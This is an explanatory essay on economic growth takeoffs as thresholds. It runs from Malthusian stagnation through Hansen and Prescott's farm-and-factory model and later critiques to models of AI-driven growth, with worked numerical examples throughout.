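# Growth takeoff as a threshold, from Malthusian stagnation to models of AI-driven growth

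## Malthusian stagnation, sustained growth and what a threshold is

A growth takeoff is an economy's lasting shift from a slower growth path to a faster one. The standard example is the Industrial Revolution. In Britain, an hour of work produced goods worth 82 cents in 1700 and 84 cents in 1780, at 1985 US prices. By 1989 it produced $18.55 worth, about 22 times the 1780 figure. Hansen and Prescott (1998), in *Malthus to Solow*, take these figures from the economic historian Angus Maddison. Galor (2026), in *Engines of Growth and Inequality in the Wealth of Nations*, writes that world income per head has risen fourteen-fold over the past two centuries, after millennia in which living standards hardly changed.

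People kept inventing during those millennia, but better technology fed more people and left the average person about as poor as before. Economists call this Malthusian stagnation, after Thomas Malthus, who described it in 1798. Sustained growth, meaning lasting growth in income per head, began around 1800.

Some economists think slow, steady accumulation of machines, knowledge or people can produce such a change by itself. They usually posit a threshold, which is a level of capital, technology, population or feedback beyond which the economy follows a different growth path. If crossing a threshold caused the Industrial Revolution, there may be another ahead. Korinek (2024) argues in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any cognitive work a person can, would end the industrial age much as industry ended the Malthusian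 one.

### What capital can do on its own

A production function is a formula that turns quantities of inputs into a quantity of output. A common one for a modern economy is

Y = A · K^α · L^(1−α)

where Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings, software) and L is labour. The exponent α lies between 0 and 1. In competitive markets it equals the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, roughly a third in rich countries.

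A is total factor productivity (TFP), the output an economy gets from given quantities of inputs. Economists can't observe it directly, so they calculate it as A = Y / (K^α · L^(1−α)). It therefore covers everything that raises output without adding capital or labour, from better engines to better management.

Doubling capital and labour together doubles output. Doubling capital alone, with α at one third, multiplies output by 2^(1/3), or about 1.26. Each further machine per worker adds less than the one before, which is what economists mean by diminishing returns. The output that one more unit of capital adds is

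αA · (L/K)^(1−α)

and it shrinks as capital per worker rises.

Capital grows when people save part of output and invest it, and it shrinks as machines wear out. With a saving rate s and a fraction δ of capital wearing out each year, the yearly change in capital is

ΔK = sY − δK

Wear and tear rises in proportion to the stock of machines. Output, and therefore saving, rises less than in proportion. At some point all of saving goes on replacement and the stock stops growing. Economists call this resting point the steady state, and the model the Solow model, after Robert Solow's paper of 1956. With constant population and technology, capital per worker settles at

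K/L = (sA/δ)^(1/(1−α))

Suppose A is 1, people save 20 percent of output and 5 percent of capital wears out each year. Capital per worker settles at 8 and output per worker at 2. Saving per worker is then 0.4, just enough to replace the capital that wears out. If people start saving 30 percent, the economy grows until capital per worker reaches 14.7 and output per worker reaches 2.45, and then it stops growing.

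Lasting growth in this model has to come from A. If TFP rises at a steady rate, income per head grows at that rate divided by (1−α), or one and a half times as fast when α is a third, because better technology also supports more capital per head. In Galor's summary of Solow's result, capital accumulation gives a transitory gain and only technological progress gives a lasting one. On the Solow model alone, saving more and building more machines cannot bring about a takeoff.

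### The Malthusian mechanism

The Solow model also fails to explain why income per head stagnated before 1800. Technology had improved for thousands of years, and in the model this should have raised income per head. The Malthusian model explains the stagnation with two assumptions, which *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch* (Ashraf and Galor, 2011) identifies as essential: population grows faster when people are better off, and land is in fixed supply, so more workers on the same land each produce less.

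Take a farming economy in which land, T, enters production with an exponent of 0.3:

Y = A · K^0.1 · L^0.6 · T^0.3

Now let TFP rise by 3.2 percent over a generation of 35 years. With the same number of people and the same tools, income per head would rise by 3.2 percent. But better-fed families raise more surviving children, and the children have to work the same land. Each additional 1 percent of people lowers output per head by about 0.3 percent, even if they bring 1 percent more capital with them. The gain has vanished once population has grown by a factor n for which n^0.3 equals 1.032, which gives

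n = 1.032^(1/0.3) ≈ 1.11

Population, capital and output all grow by about 11 percent a generation, or 0.3 percent a year, so income per head stays constant. Over ten generations, TFP rises by 37 percent and population nearly triples.

These numbers are Hansen and Prescott's settings for England before 1800. They observed population growth of about 0.3 percent a year, assumed constant income per head, and worked back to the 3.2 percent. They lacked good data on how income was divided in the period, so they chose the exponents for labour and capital, which left 0.3 for land. The example therefore shows that the mechanism is consistent, but it does not measure how fast medieval technology improved.

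In Ashraf and Galor's version of the Malthusian model, income stagnates at the level where each adult has one surviving child. (For simplicity, each child has one parent.) Parents spend a constant fraction f of their income y on children, and each child costs c to raise, so an adult has fy/c surviving children. This number is one, and population is stable, when y = c/f. That level doesn't depend on technology, so a better plough raises income only temporarily, while the increase in population is permanent. If technology improves continuously, income settles somewhat above c/f, just high enough for population to keep up.

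The Black Death tests the direction of the Malthusian mechanism in England, because it cut the population in the fourteenth century for reasons unrelated to wages. Hansen and Prescott report that between 1410 and 1510 population was about a third below its trend and real wages were more than 50 percent above their normal level. Wages fell back as population recovered, and the real wage in 1264 was no lower than the average for 1750–1800. Wages moved in the direction Malthus would have predicted, but they rose more than the mechanism implies. With land's exponent at 0.3, a population one third smaller should raise wages by about 13 percent, or 18 percent if all the capital survived. Either something besides the scarcity of workers lifted wages, or the price index behind the series, which Hansen and Prescott call far from ideal, exaggerates the rise.

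Ashraf and Galor tested the theory across countries for the years 1, 1000 and 1500. They needed a measure of technology that population had not caused, so they used the time since a region took up farming, which depended in part on how many wild plants and animals suitable for domestication lived there. Regions that started earlier had denser populations in all three years. Their incomes per head were not detectably higher, and the estimated effect on income was about a tenth of the effect on density. The evidence on income is weaker because income estimates for the period are so scarce that Ashraf and Galor could not check the result using the number of wild species, as they did for density.

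### Why it matters which inputs people can reproduce

The same formula applies to the farming economy and the Solow economy. An input is reproducible if investing output can produce more of it, and fixed if nothing can. When TFP rises by 1 percent and every reproducible input expands along with output, output rises by about 1 percent divided by the exponent on whatever stays fixed. In the farming economy only land is fixed, so the divisor is 0.3 and output grows more than three times as fast as TFP. In the industrial economy labour barely responds to income, so the divisor is about two thirds.

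By that reasoning, farming societies should have turned technical progress into output more effectively than industrial ones. In a sense they did, but the input they reproduced was people, who also had to be fed from that output. Industrial societies reproduce machines, which add to output without adding to the number of people who share it.

Korinek organizes economic history around this point, giving each age its own production function. F stands for any function that combines the inputs, and M stands for machines that do people's work, meaning robots and the computing power that runs AI.

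| Age | Production function | Reproducible inputs | Scarce input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malthusian | Y = A · F(T, L) | people | land |
| Industrial | Y = A · F(K, L) | capital | labour |
| AGI | Y = A · F(K, L + M) | capital and machines | none in the simple model |

In the Malthusian age, land was the valuable input, and an extra worker added only enough output for subsistence. In the industrial age, population grew too slowly to keep pace with capital and technology, so labour became the scarce input. In Korinek's account, wages rose in parallel with a roughly twenty-fold increase in the output of advanced countries. In the third age, labour and machines enter production as a sum, L + M, which assumes that a machine can replace a worker at a constant rate in every task. Investment can then produce machines that do the work of labour, just as it now produces factories. Korinek assumes, for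 the sake of argument, that AGI exists, along with robots capable of any physical job. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches a similar form from a model of separate tasks. Once computers do all the work that is essential for growth, output is linear in computing power and labour, and the expansion of computing power drives growth.

In today's economy, capital and labour are some way from being perfect substitutes. Economists measure how easily one input replaces another by the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, the inputs are gross substitutes and a plentiful one can make up for a scarce one; if it is below 1, they are gross complements and the scarce one limits output. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review revised in 2025, Trammell and Korinek (2023) read the evidence as placing the elasticity between capital and labour at or below 1.

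"None" in the table's last cell is also too strong, because Korinek's own paper later lists land, energy and raw materials among the things that nobody can reproduce at will. Trammell and Korinek put a fixed input back in with an exponent of 5 percent, about the upper end of natural resources' current share of income. The divisor then falls from two thirds to 0.05, so steady TFP growth of 1.3 percent a year, which gives growth of about 2 percent in the industrial economy, would give 26 percent. That is much faster but still finite, and it depends on resources keeping a constant share of income. If machines and resources are gross complements, the fixed resource eventually becomes the new bottleneck.

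### Three meanings of "threshold"

Economists use "threshold" in at least three senses. Distinguishing them makes much of the disagreement about takeoffs easier to follow.

One kind of threshold is the point at which a known way of producing becomes profitable. Until enough capital or technology has accumulated, nobody could make money with it at current wages and prices. Hansen and Prescott explain the Industrial Revolution this way, with factories as the technology that becomes profitable. *On the Transition to Sustained Growth* (Ravikumar and Vandenbroucke, 2025) describes that transition as occurring when capital and TFP "reach a threshold". The change need not be abrupt. In the paper's own simplified version, workers leave the land gradually, and growth rises slowly towards its new rate.

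A threshold can also be the point at which a stagnant equilibrium ceases to exist. An equilibrium is stable if the economy returns to it after a disturbance, as English wages did once population had recovered from the plague. Small improvements cannot break a stable equilibrium, since population growth undoes them. In *Unified Growth Theory*, Galor (2024) therefore asks how an economy could leave a globally stable equilibrium without a push from outside. His answer is that slow changes in technology and population eventually eliminate the equilibrium, an idea that goes back to the model he and David Weil published in 2000 in *Population, Technology, and Growth*. Collins, in *Galor's Unified Growth Theory*, says that the Malthusian state in these models is a process leading to its own end, not an equilibrium. The two descriptions differ mainly in time scale. Over a few generations income returns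 to its old level, while over many centuries the forces that return it there change.

The third use of the word concerns feedback. Suppose the growth rate g of some stock X, say technology, depends on how much of it there already is:

g = c · X^ε

The growth rate falls as X rises if ε is negative, stays constant if ε is zero, and rises without any further help if ε is positive, so the threshold is zero. If growth starts at 2 percent a year and ε is 0.5, growth has doubled to 4 percent by the time X has quadrupled, and the formula reaches infinity after 100 years. Economists call this hyperbolic growth. If ε is −0.5 instead, growth has halved to 1 percent by the time X has quadrupled. No real economy can follow the hyperbolic formula to infinity, so it matters how far the formula holds.

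Showing that a feedback exists does not settle whether it is strong enough for a takeoff, or who benefits from it. Galor holds that population and technology reinforced each other from the beginning of human history, because more people meant more inventors, more demand for inventions and more specialisation. For nearly all of that time, the result was a larger population rather than higher living standards.

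*Growth Take-Offs* (Doepke, 2018) lists falling fertility, structural change (such as workers moving out of farming) and accelerating technological progress as possible triggers of a takeoff. A model can combine any of these triggers with more than one kind of threshold.

### A change in a stock and a change in structure

Capital, population and the level of technology are stocks, quantities that build up or run down over time. Hansen and Prescott use "structure" to mean the parameters that describe preferences, technology and policy, such as the exponents in a production function. They argue that an economy can move from stagnation to growth without any change in its structure. They contrast this with work by Robert Lucas, and by Gary Becker, Kevin Murphy and Robert Tamura, in which the economy takes off only if the return on education and skills changes. That leaves open why the return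 changed when it did, whereas a stock can cross a threshold by continuing to grow.

Whether a quantity counts as part of a model's structure or as an outcome depends on what the modeller leaves unexplained. Hansen and Prescott take the growth rate of TFP as given, so it is part of their model's structure, whereas in Galor's theory it results from population and education. The strength of feedback, ε in the formula above, is a parameter if nothing in the model changes it. Growth can then accelerate from the start without any stock crossing a threshold.

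Trammell and Korinek show that a single formula can produce the last two rows of Korinek's table, even though the table gives each age its own formula. In their model, people can build capital either as ordinary equipment or as robots that do labour's work, at a cost that never changes. While capital per worker is low, labour is cheap and nobody builds robots, so the economy behaves like the industrial one. Wages rise with capital per worker, and past a certain ratio of capital to labour, robots become worth building, even though no parameter has changed. Forecasts of full automation in the near future do rely on a parameter changing, because they assume that machines will quickly become cheaper or more capable. Trammell and Korinek's longer-run claim requires only that machines able to do all work can be built at some cost, and that wages keep rising.

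## The view that a new technology waits until it is profitable

Hansen and Prescott's model has to explain why factories, which would have lost money for centuries, began to pay around 1800.

### One good and two ways to make it

The economy in the model has a single good, which people can consume or invest. They can produce it on family farms, with what Hansen and Prescott call the Malthus technology, or in factories, with the Solow technology:

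Farms: Y_M = A_M · K_M^φ · L_M^μ · T^(1−φ−μ)

Factories: Y_S = A_S · K_S^α · L_S^(1−α)

Only farms need land. The exponents φ and μ are the shares of farm output that go to capital and labour, and land gets the rest. Workers and capital move freely between farms and factories. Farm TFP, A_M, and factory TFP, A_S, each grow at a constant rate that is exogenous, meaning that nothing in the economy affects it. A_S therefore rises even if nobody does research or runs a factory.

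In the model, people live for two periods of 35 years. The young work, consume part of their wages and spend the rest on capital and land. The old live on the income from both and sell their land to the young. Their capital wears out completely. In the numerical version, the young always save half their wages, so the results don't depend on people becoming thriftier.

Population growth depends on how much the young consume. As consumption doubles from its Malthusian level, population growth rises linearly until each generation is twice as large as the last. It then falls linearly, reaching zero when consumption is 18 times the Malthusian level. Hansen and Prescott based this curve on data that Robert Lucas collected for regions of the world since 1750. They don't explain why richer people eventually have fewer children, a question that theories of fertility and education address.

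Because the model assumes a single good, demand can never hold up the switch to factories. A factory's output is as good as a farm's for every purpose, including eating. In a similar model that John Laitner wrote in 1997, farms and factories make different goods, and factories take over only if people's spending shifts towards factory goods in a particular way as they get richer.

### When the first factory pays

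Suppose a factory owner wants to produce one unit of the good as cheaply as possible, at a total cost of c. With this production function, the owner spends a fraction α of the cost on capital and 1−α on labour. That pays for αc/r units of capital, where r is the rental rate, and (1−α)c/w workers, where w is the wage. Since these inputs have to produce exactly one unit,

1 = A_S · (αc/r)^α · ((1−α)c/w)^(1−α)

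and solving for the cost gives

c = (1/A_S) · (r/α)^α · (w/(1−α))^(1−α)

The good has a price of 1, because the model measures wages and rents in units of it. A factory therefore makes a profit if c is below 1, or

A_S > (r/α)^α · (w/(1−α))^(1−α)

The right-hand side is the bar that factory productivity has to clear. It depends only on what capital and labour cost, and before the first factory opens, farming alone determines that. In competitive markets each input earns what one more unit of it would add to output:

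w = μ · A_M · K^φ · L^(μ−1) · T^(1−φ−μ)

r = φ · A_M · K^(φ−1) · L^μ · T^(1−φ−μ)

Substituting these into the entry condition turns the bar into

(φ/α)^α · (μ/(1−α))^(1−α) · A_M · K^(φ−α) · L^(μ+α−1) · T^(1−φ−μ)

Hansen and Prescott set α at 0.4, while φ and μ are 0.1 and 0.6, as in the earlier farming example. Labour's exponent is then zero and the number of workers drops out. The first constant is 0.25^0.4, or 0.574, and the second is 1. What remains is

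A_S > 0.574 · A_M · (T/K)^0.3

The paper gives only the general condition, and the example here applies its numbers. In an economy with one unit each of land, labour, capital and farm TFP, farms pay a wage of 0.6 and a capital rental rate of 0.1. If factory TFP, A_S, is 0.5, a unit of factory output costs 1.15 to make and sells for 1, so no factory opens. If A_S is 0.6, the unit costs 0.96 and the first factory opens.

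Farming never stops, because land has no other use and its rent falls until someone finds it worth farming. The economy therefore moves from farms alone to farms and factories together, with farming's share shrinking towards zero.

### What capital does to the bar

More capital per acre lowers the productivity that factories need to be profitable. When capital rises by 1 percent, the rental rate falls by 0.9 percent and the wage rises by 0.1 percent. Capital makes up 40 percent of costs in factories, against 10 percent on farms, so the lower rental rate reduces factories' costs by more than the higher wage raises them, and their unit cost falls by 0.3 percent.

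A change in population has no such effect. Fewer workers mean higher wages and cheaper capital, and for a factory with these cost shares the two changes cancel exactly, so a plague that raises wages by a fifth leaves the first factory as unprofitable as before.

Along the Malthusian path, the productivity at which factories become profitable stays constant, so accumulating capital does not bring their adoption any closer. Better farming raises this threshold by 3.2 percent per generation. Capital and population each grow by 11 percent over the same period, which lowers the threshold by the same factor, since 1.11^0.3 is 1.032.

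This does not depend on the value of α. The exponents on capital and labour in the general formula always add up to φ + μ − 1, the negative of land's share. On the Malthusian path, capital and labour both grow at the rate at which pressure on the land cancels the improvement in farming.

Only A_S moves, growing by a factor of 1.518 per generation, or about 1.2 percent a year, until it passes the stationary bar. Capital affects only the height of the bar. Permanently doubling the capital stock, with everything else unchanged, lowers the bar by 19 percent, so A_S reaches it about 17 years sooner. Hansen and Prescott don't report the 17-year figure, which comes from putting their growth rates into the formula. If instead capital per worker doubles permanently, and population then grows until income per head returns to its old level, the capital stock ends up 2.5 times as large and the start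 comes 23 years earlier.

These shifts are small compared with the large changes in capital. With these settings, scarcity of capital alone would delay the Industrial Revolution by 200 years only if the economy had nearly 3,000 times less capital per acre.

### The simulated Industrial Revolution

Hansen and Prescott start their simulation with six generations in which everybody farms. To run it forward, they need the initial price of land, which depends on what buyers expect land to earn from then on. They find this price by trial and error. If a guess is too low, the price of land eventually turns negative. If it is too high, land absorbs so much saving that the economy runs out of capital. They narrow the range until they reach a single price, which also indicates that the economy has only one equilibrium path for these settings.

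Within three generations of factories becoming profitable, less than 1 percent of capital and labour remains in the Malthus technology. While both technologies operate, a factory worker uses four times as much capital as a farm worker. Both workers produce the same output because labour's share is 60 percent in both technologies and workers go wherever the wage is higher.

Wages begin to rise with the first factories, and output per worker grows faster in each successive generation. In the long run, output per worker grows by a factor of 1.518^(1/0.6) per generation, doubling every 35 years, or about 2 percent a year. Hansen and Prescott chose the 1.518 to match growth in rich countries after the Second World War, so the final growth rate doesn't test the model. The model does produce the rise in growth toward that rate. TFP growth stays constant in both technologies, and growth in output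 per worker rises because a growing share of the economy uses the technology that improves faster and needs no land.

In the model, population growth rises to a peak of 2 percent a year, enough to double the population in 35 years, and then declines until about 175 years after the start. Britain's population growth also rose and then fell, but the model's peak is too high. In the figures that Hansen and Prescott cite, the British population grew by about 0.8 percent a year between 1820 and 1913.

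Land loses value relative to output, and they compare this with American farmland:

| Year | Value of US farmland, percent of GDP |
|---|---|
| 1870 | 88 |
| 1900 | 78 |
| 1929 | 37 |
| 1950 | 20 |
| 1990 | 9 |

They think the 1990 figure would probably be below 5 percent without farm subsidies. The decline agrees with the model, but the level is far off. Their equations imply that land on the Malthusian path is worth about a quarter of a generation's output, or almost nine years' worth, whereas American farmland in 1870 was worth less than one year's output. The United States in 1870 was hardly a Malthusian economy and had plenty of land, so the comparison supports little beyond the claim that land loses importance.

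The value of land also affects investment. On the Malthusian path people save 30 percent of output, but by the same equations they spend about 25 points of that on land bought from the old and only 5 on new capital. As land becomes negligible, nearly all 30 points go into capital. Investment therefore rises about sixfold as a share of output during the takeoff, even though the saving rate never changes. In the model this rise is a consequence of the takeoff, though someone looking at the investment data might well take it for the cause.

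### Whether the transition was inevitable

Hansen and Prescott write in their third proposition that the "transition from Malthus to Solow is inevitable", provided that A_S keeps growing. They kept this claim, and the claim that the economy's structure does not change, in the version published in the *American Economic Review* in 2002. The published abstract adds the prediction that land's share in production falls over time, as a result of the model rather than by assumption. According to the account in *A Unified Theory of the Evolution of International Income Levels* (Parente and Prescott, 2004), the 2002 article matches the draft in the features that determine when factories open, namely the two technologies, two-period lives and constant growth rates of TFP.

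The proposition is logically sound, because a quantity that grows at a constant rate must eventually exceed one that stands still. Population growth keeps the threshold for factory technology constant, so any positive growth of A_S is enough, even if factory technology improves no faster than farming does.

Ravikumar and Vandenbroucke's simplified model shows how much of this argument depends on population growth. Population grows at a fixed rate regardless of income, so farming alone can raise income per head, which also raises the productivity factories need to be profitable. Factories then open only if their productivity grows faster than income per head does in the farming economy. In a Malthusian economy, income per head does not grow, so any growth in factory productivity meets this condition.

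The weak point is that A_S, the productivity of factories, grows before anyone runs one. In the simulation, nobody runs a factory for six generations, yet factory productivity rises eightfold between the first and the last of them. It grows more than ten times as fast as farm productivity, which improves by about 0.09 percent a year even though the whole population works on farms. If factory productivity had grown at its simulated rate since 1264, when Hansen and Prescott's wage data begin, it would have risen about 600-fold by 1800 with no factory in use.

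Some growth before first use is plausible. Millwrights, clockmakers and scientists learned things that factory owners later needed, and Hansen and Prescott refer to a growing stock of "useable knowledge" rather than experience in factories. But they took the growth rate from a period when industrial firms were spending heavily on improving their methods, and there is little reason to expect the same rate before there were factories to improve.

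Parente and Prescott accept part of this objection. They argue that the historical record suggests modern methods improved modestly in the eighteenth century and much faster afterwards. In their version, A_S grows at farming's rate until 1700. Its growth rate then rises linearly to half its modern level in 1825, and linearly again to the full 1.2 percent a year in 1925. The simulated economy takes 150 years to reach the point where 95 percent of its output comes from the modern technology. Growth in income per head averages less than 1 percent a year until 1825 and approaches 2 percent by 1900. Income per head in 1990 is about 28 times its level in 1700.

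That path is closer to the British record, but as Parente and Prescott say, the slow early growth mainly reflects their assumption about A_S. They build the acceleration of technology into the model, and the takeoff begins when that acceleration begins. The model still explains why income per head stagnated until then, but it no longer explains much about why growth picked up.

Neither version predicts when the takeoff happens. Parente and Prescott set A_S at 0.53 in 1675 because this value makes factories profitable in 1700. Ravikumar and Vandenbroucke (2026) observe in *Agricultural Employment and the Economic Transition from Malthus to Solow* that modellers typically adjust the parameters of such models until the transition starts at the historical date. The slower A_S grows before the takeoff, the more the date depends on the parameters chosen. At farming's rate of 0.09 percent a year,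 A_S would take 117 years to make up a 10 percent shortfall, so a small, unobservable difference in medieval knowledge would decide whether the Industrial Revolution came in 1700 or after 1800.

So "inevitable" means only that stagnation cannot last if usable knowledge of a land-free technology grows without limit. The model assumes this growth, so it doesn't show whether such knowledge would have grown without limit in a world of farmers.

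### Barriers to using what people know

Hansen and Prescott leave out institutions that might stop people from adopting a technology, but they say in their conclusion that policies that keep A_S low can affect when, if ever, an industrial revolution occurs. They suggest that this may be why it came first in England and not in China, where the stock of usable knowledge may have been larger.

Parente and Prescott turned the remark into a theory of why countries started at such different dates. They split factory TFP into two parts, E · A_S. The knowledge A_S is the same everywhere, while E, a number between 0 and 1, measures how efficiently a country's rules let its firms use that knowledge. If a work rule forces every factory to employ twice the workers and twice the machines it needs, output from given inputs is half of what it could be, and E is 0.5. Other barriers, such as permits, bribes,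 severance payments or outright bans, raise the cost of adopting a better technology. Parente and Prescott think this second group matters more in practice, and that governments usually impose such constraints to protect people whose living depends on existing production methods.

A country opens its first factories when E · A_S exceeds the threshold. If a country with E = 1 starts in 1700, Parente and Prescott's path for A_S implies that a country with E = 1/2 starts around 1860 and one with E = 1/5 around 1950. These dates are only calculated from their assumptions, but they agree with their own finding that plausible differences in efficiency can delay the start by more than two centuries. India began nearly 200 years after Britain, and its income per head fell from 50 percent of the leading country's in 1770 to 5 percent in 1970.

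Differences in saving have much less effect on when a country adopts the new technology, a conclusion Parente and Prescott reached in earlier work. A country that saves less has less capital, so the new technology must become more productive before it is profitable to use. But even large differences in capital change the adoption date by decades at most.

The same E also has to explain why some late starters never caught up, and Latin America provides a rough test of whether it can. Income per head there has been about a quarter of the leader's for a century. In the Solow model a country's relative income in the long run is E^(1/(1−α)), so a quarter requires an E of about 0.44. A country with that E would have started around 1880. Parente and Prescott put the Latin American start somewhere between the second half of the nineteenth century and the beginning of the twentieth, so the same E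 fits both the income gap and the starting date fairly well.

There is less direct evidence on E. Parente and Prescott cite a study by Simeon Djankov and colleagues of the legal steps needed to start a business in 75 countries. The number of procedures ranged from 2 in Canada to 20 in Bolivia, and the minimum official time from 2 days in Canada to 174 in Mozambique. These figures make large barriers plausible, but nobody knows how to convert days of waiting into a value of E. The figures also describe countries around 2000, while the theory depends on the barriers of 1750 or 1850.

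Barriers explain late starts better than they explain the first one. By 1900 anyone could visit a cotton mill, so it is reasonable to say that Indian and British firms had access to the same knowledge, but in 1700 there were no mills to copy. Even if A_S was the same everywhere and England merely had the fewest barriers, the theory still has to explain why A_S was rising.

England's relative prosperity makes the problem slightly worse. Parente and Prescott argue that societies before 1700 kept their populations large enough to defend their land, so countries that were easy to defend, such as England and Japan, could have fewer people and higher incomes. But by the entry condition, a country with twice the wage and the same rental rate needs A_S to be 52 percent higher before the new technology is profitable. At 1.2 percent growth a year, that takes an extra generation. Other things equal,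 England should therefore have industrialized later than its poorer neighbours. Either its barriers were low enough to offset its higher wages, or factories saved labour in a way that the model's fixed cost shares rule out.

If E is low but constant, the barrier only delays an industrial revolution, because A_S eventually grows past any threshold. To prevent one permanently, a government would have to tighten its restrictions as fast as knowledge advanced, or stop knowledge from advancing.

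### Dating the start from farm employment

Modellers usually choose the transition's start date to fit income data, so the same data cannot confirm that date. Ravikumar and Vandenbroucke avoid this circularity by using only farm employment data to date the transition.

Their model keeps the farm and factory technologies but has labour as the only input besides land. Workers leave the land until one more farm worker would add exactly as much output as a factory worker. As factory productivity grows at a constant rate, farm employment has to fall at a constant rate to keep the two equal. The logarithm of farming's share of employment therefore falls in a straight line from the day the first factory opens, when the share is 100 percent. To find that day, one fits the line to recent data and extends it backwards. If the share is h today and falls at a rate d, the transition began

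−ln(h)/d

years ago. American farms employed 9 percent of workers in 1954, and the share has been falling by about 3.1 percent a year. That gives 76 years and a start in 1878. Using all the annual data from 1949 to 2016, Ravikumar and Vandenbroucke get 1875.

They then test the result against income data in two ways. Growth in income per head should be higher after the estimated date than before it, and should go on rising. For the United States and the United Kingdom it is and does. The model also implies that the gap between current growth and long-run growth shrinks each year by the same factor as the farm share. They estimate the two factors separately:

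| Country | Estimated start | Yearly factor, farm share | Yearly factor, growth gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 1812 | 0.979 | 0.997 |
| Japan | 1874 | 0.975 | 0.976 |
| United States | 1875 | 0.969 | 0.977 |
| France | 1889 | 0.975 | 0.960 |
| Germany | 1908 | 0.965 | 0.897 |
| India | 1965 | 0.985 | 0.986 |
| China | 1977 | 0.968 | 0.983 |
| Rwanda | 1992 | 0.980 | 0.305 |

Some of the dates agree well with other accounts. Japan's date is six years after the Meiji restoration of 1868, which began the country's industrialization, and Britain's is close to the 1800 that Hansen and Prescott use. The method also works for countries without long income records, countries that other studies of the transition mostly ignore.

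The British factors, 0.979 and 0.997, imply very different speeds, although Ravikumar and Vandenbroucke describe them as almost equal. Both are close to 1, but a gap halves in 33 years at 0.979 and in about 230 years at 0.997. The two half-lives for India are close, at 45 and 48 years. For Britain, the country the theory was built to explain, farm employment is a poor guide to how quickly growth approached its modern rate.

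The straight line also fits poorly in places. In 1900 farms employed about 40 percent of workers in both France and the United States. The American line predicts 46 percent for that year, which is decent for an extrapolation from data that begin in 1949, but the French line predicts 75 percent. French workers had been leaving farms long before 1889, and then left more slowly than Americans did, so farms still employed 26 percent of them in 1954. Ravikumar and Vandenbroucke call the French share an anomaly and concede that some of their dates may be a few decades late. Their date for Germany, 1908, surely is, since the country was already a leading industrial power by then.

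Part of the problem is that farming is an imperfect proxy for the Malthus technology. Parente and Prescott warn against equating the two. They define traditional production as a household making much of what it consumes, and they place a farm with tractors and synthetic fertilizer in the modern sector. By that definition, most American farm workers in 2016 were using the Solow technology, but the employment method counts all of them as using the Malthus technology.

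The definition affects how long a takeoff lasts as well as when it starts. In Hansen and Prescott's simulation, the old technology's share of labour falls below 1 percent in about a century. At the rates in the table, farming's share would take about 145 years to fall that far in the United States and over 210 in the United Kingdom.

Farm employment can show that growth was higher after a certain date, but it is much weaker evidence that anything special happened on that date. The method assumes that factories first became profitable on a particular day, and then calculates that day. If growth had been accelerating smoothly since 1700, with no threshold, it would also have been higher after 1812 than before, and still rising.

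## The view that capital accumulation can do it alone or needs a push

In Hansen and Prescott's model, the economy leaves stagnation by adopting a second technology. An economy with a single technology that never improves can also keep growing, as long as capital can replace labour easily enough.

### When growth from capital alone lasts

In the basic Solow model, growth from capital stops because the output from a further machine eventually falls almost to zero. The production function in that model fixes the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour at 1. Economists use a more general function, known as the CES function (for "constant elasticity of substitution"), to allow other values:

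Y = A · [aK^ρ + (1−a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here a is the weight on capital, between 0 and 1, and ρ determines the elasticity, which equals 1/(1−ρ). If ρ is 0.5, the elasticity is 2. Output per unit of capital is then

Y/K = A · [a + (1−a)(L/K)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

As capital per worker rises, L/K falls towards zero. If the elasticity of substitution is above 1, ρ is positive, so the labour term also falls towards zero and Y/K falls towards a positive limit, A·a^(1/ρ). If the elasticity is 1 or less, Y/K falls towards zero.

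Each unit of capital therefore pays for at least s·A·a^(1/ρ) units of new capital a year. If a fraction δ of capital wears out each year and population grows at the rate n, capital per worker keeps rising for ever when

s · A · a^(1/ρ) > δ + n

The result goes back to *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth*, the 1956 paper in which Solow introduced his growth model. He worked through the case of an elasticity of 2 and found that output per head can rise without limit if people save enough. John Pitchford extended this to every elasticity in an essay that appears in Dowrick, Pitchford and Turnovsky (2004), *Economic Growth and Macroeconomic Dynamics*. In 1990, Larry Jones and Rodolfo Manuelli brought the idea into the newer growth theory, using a model in which households choose how much to save.

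Suppose the elasticity is 2, a is 0.33, people save 25 percent of output, and depreciation plus population growth total 6 percent a year. Then a^(1/ρ) is 0.33², or 0.109, and the critical value of A is 0.06/(0.25 × 0.109), or about 2.2.

| A | Output per worker in the long run | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | stops at 4.2 | 33 percent |
| 2 | stops at 400 | 5 percent |
| 3 | grows 2.2 percent a year | falls towards zero |
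| 6 | grows 10.3 percent a year | falls towards zero |

A slow rise in A from 2 to 3 turns an economy that would eventually stall into one that grows for ever, although the form of production has not changed. A higher saving rate can have the same effect. With A at 2, raising the saving rate from 25 to 30 percent replaces the stall with lasting growth of about 0.5 percent a year. In the ordinary Solow model, a higher saving rate raises the level of income but not its long-run growth.

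Wages also grow forever in the last two rows, but more slowly than output. With an elasticity of 2, they grow half as fast in the long run, so at A = 3 they rise by 1.1 percent a year while labour's share of income shrinks.

Capital accumulation keeps growth going but doesn't speed it up, so none of this is yet a takeoff. Pitchford showed that if the growth condition holds and A stays constant, growth slows towards its long-run rate. At A = 3, output per worker grows by 4.8 percent a year when capital per worker is 100, and the rate then declines towards 2.2 percent. Growth accelerates only if A rises, and the growth rate keeps rising if A does.

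### How far away the critical value is

The number 2.2 means little by itself, because the value of A depends on the units in which one measures capital. Capital's share of income gives a comparison that doesn't depend on units. In a steady state, s·Y/K equals δ + n. If capital earns a fraction θ of income in that steady state, the floor under Y/K is θ^(1/ρ) times the current Y/K. TFP therefore has to rise by a factor of

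(1/θ)^(1/ρ)

before capital alone can sustain growth. With capital's share at one third, and TFP growing at the 1.3 percent a year used earlier for the industrial economy, the formula gives:

| Elasticity of substitution | Necessary rise in TFP | Years at 1.3 percent a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 243-fold | 425 |
| 1.5 | 27-fold | 255 |
| 2 | 9-fold | 170 |
| 3 | 5.2-fold | 128 |

So the elasticity matters far more than the saving rate. De La Grandville (2007), in *The 1956 contribution to economic growth theory by Robert Solow*, points out that the elasticity also has a threshold value. In the worked example with A = 3, the threshold is about 1.8. Trammell and Korinek read the measured elasticity as 1 or lower, and at such values no rise in TFP is large enough for capital accumulation alone to produce a takeoff.

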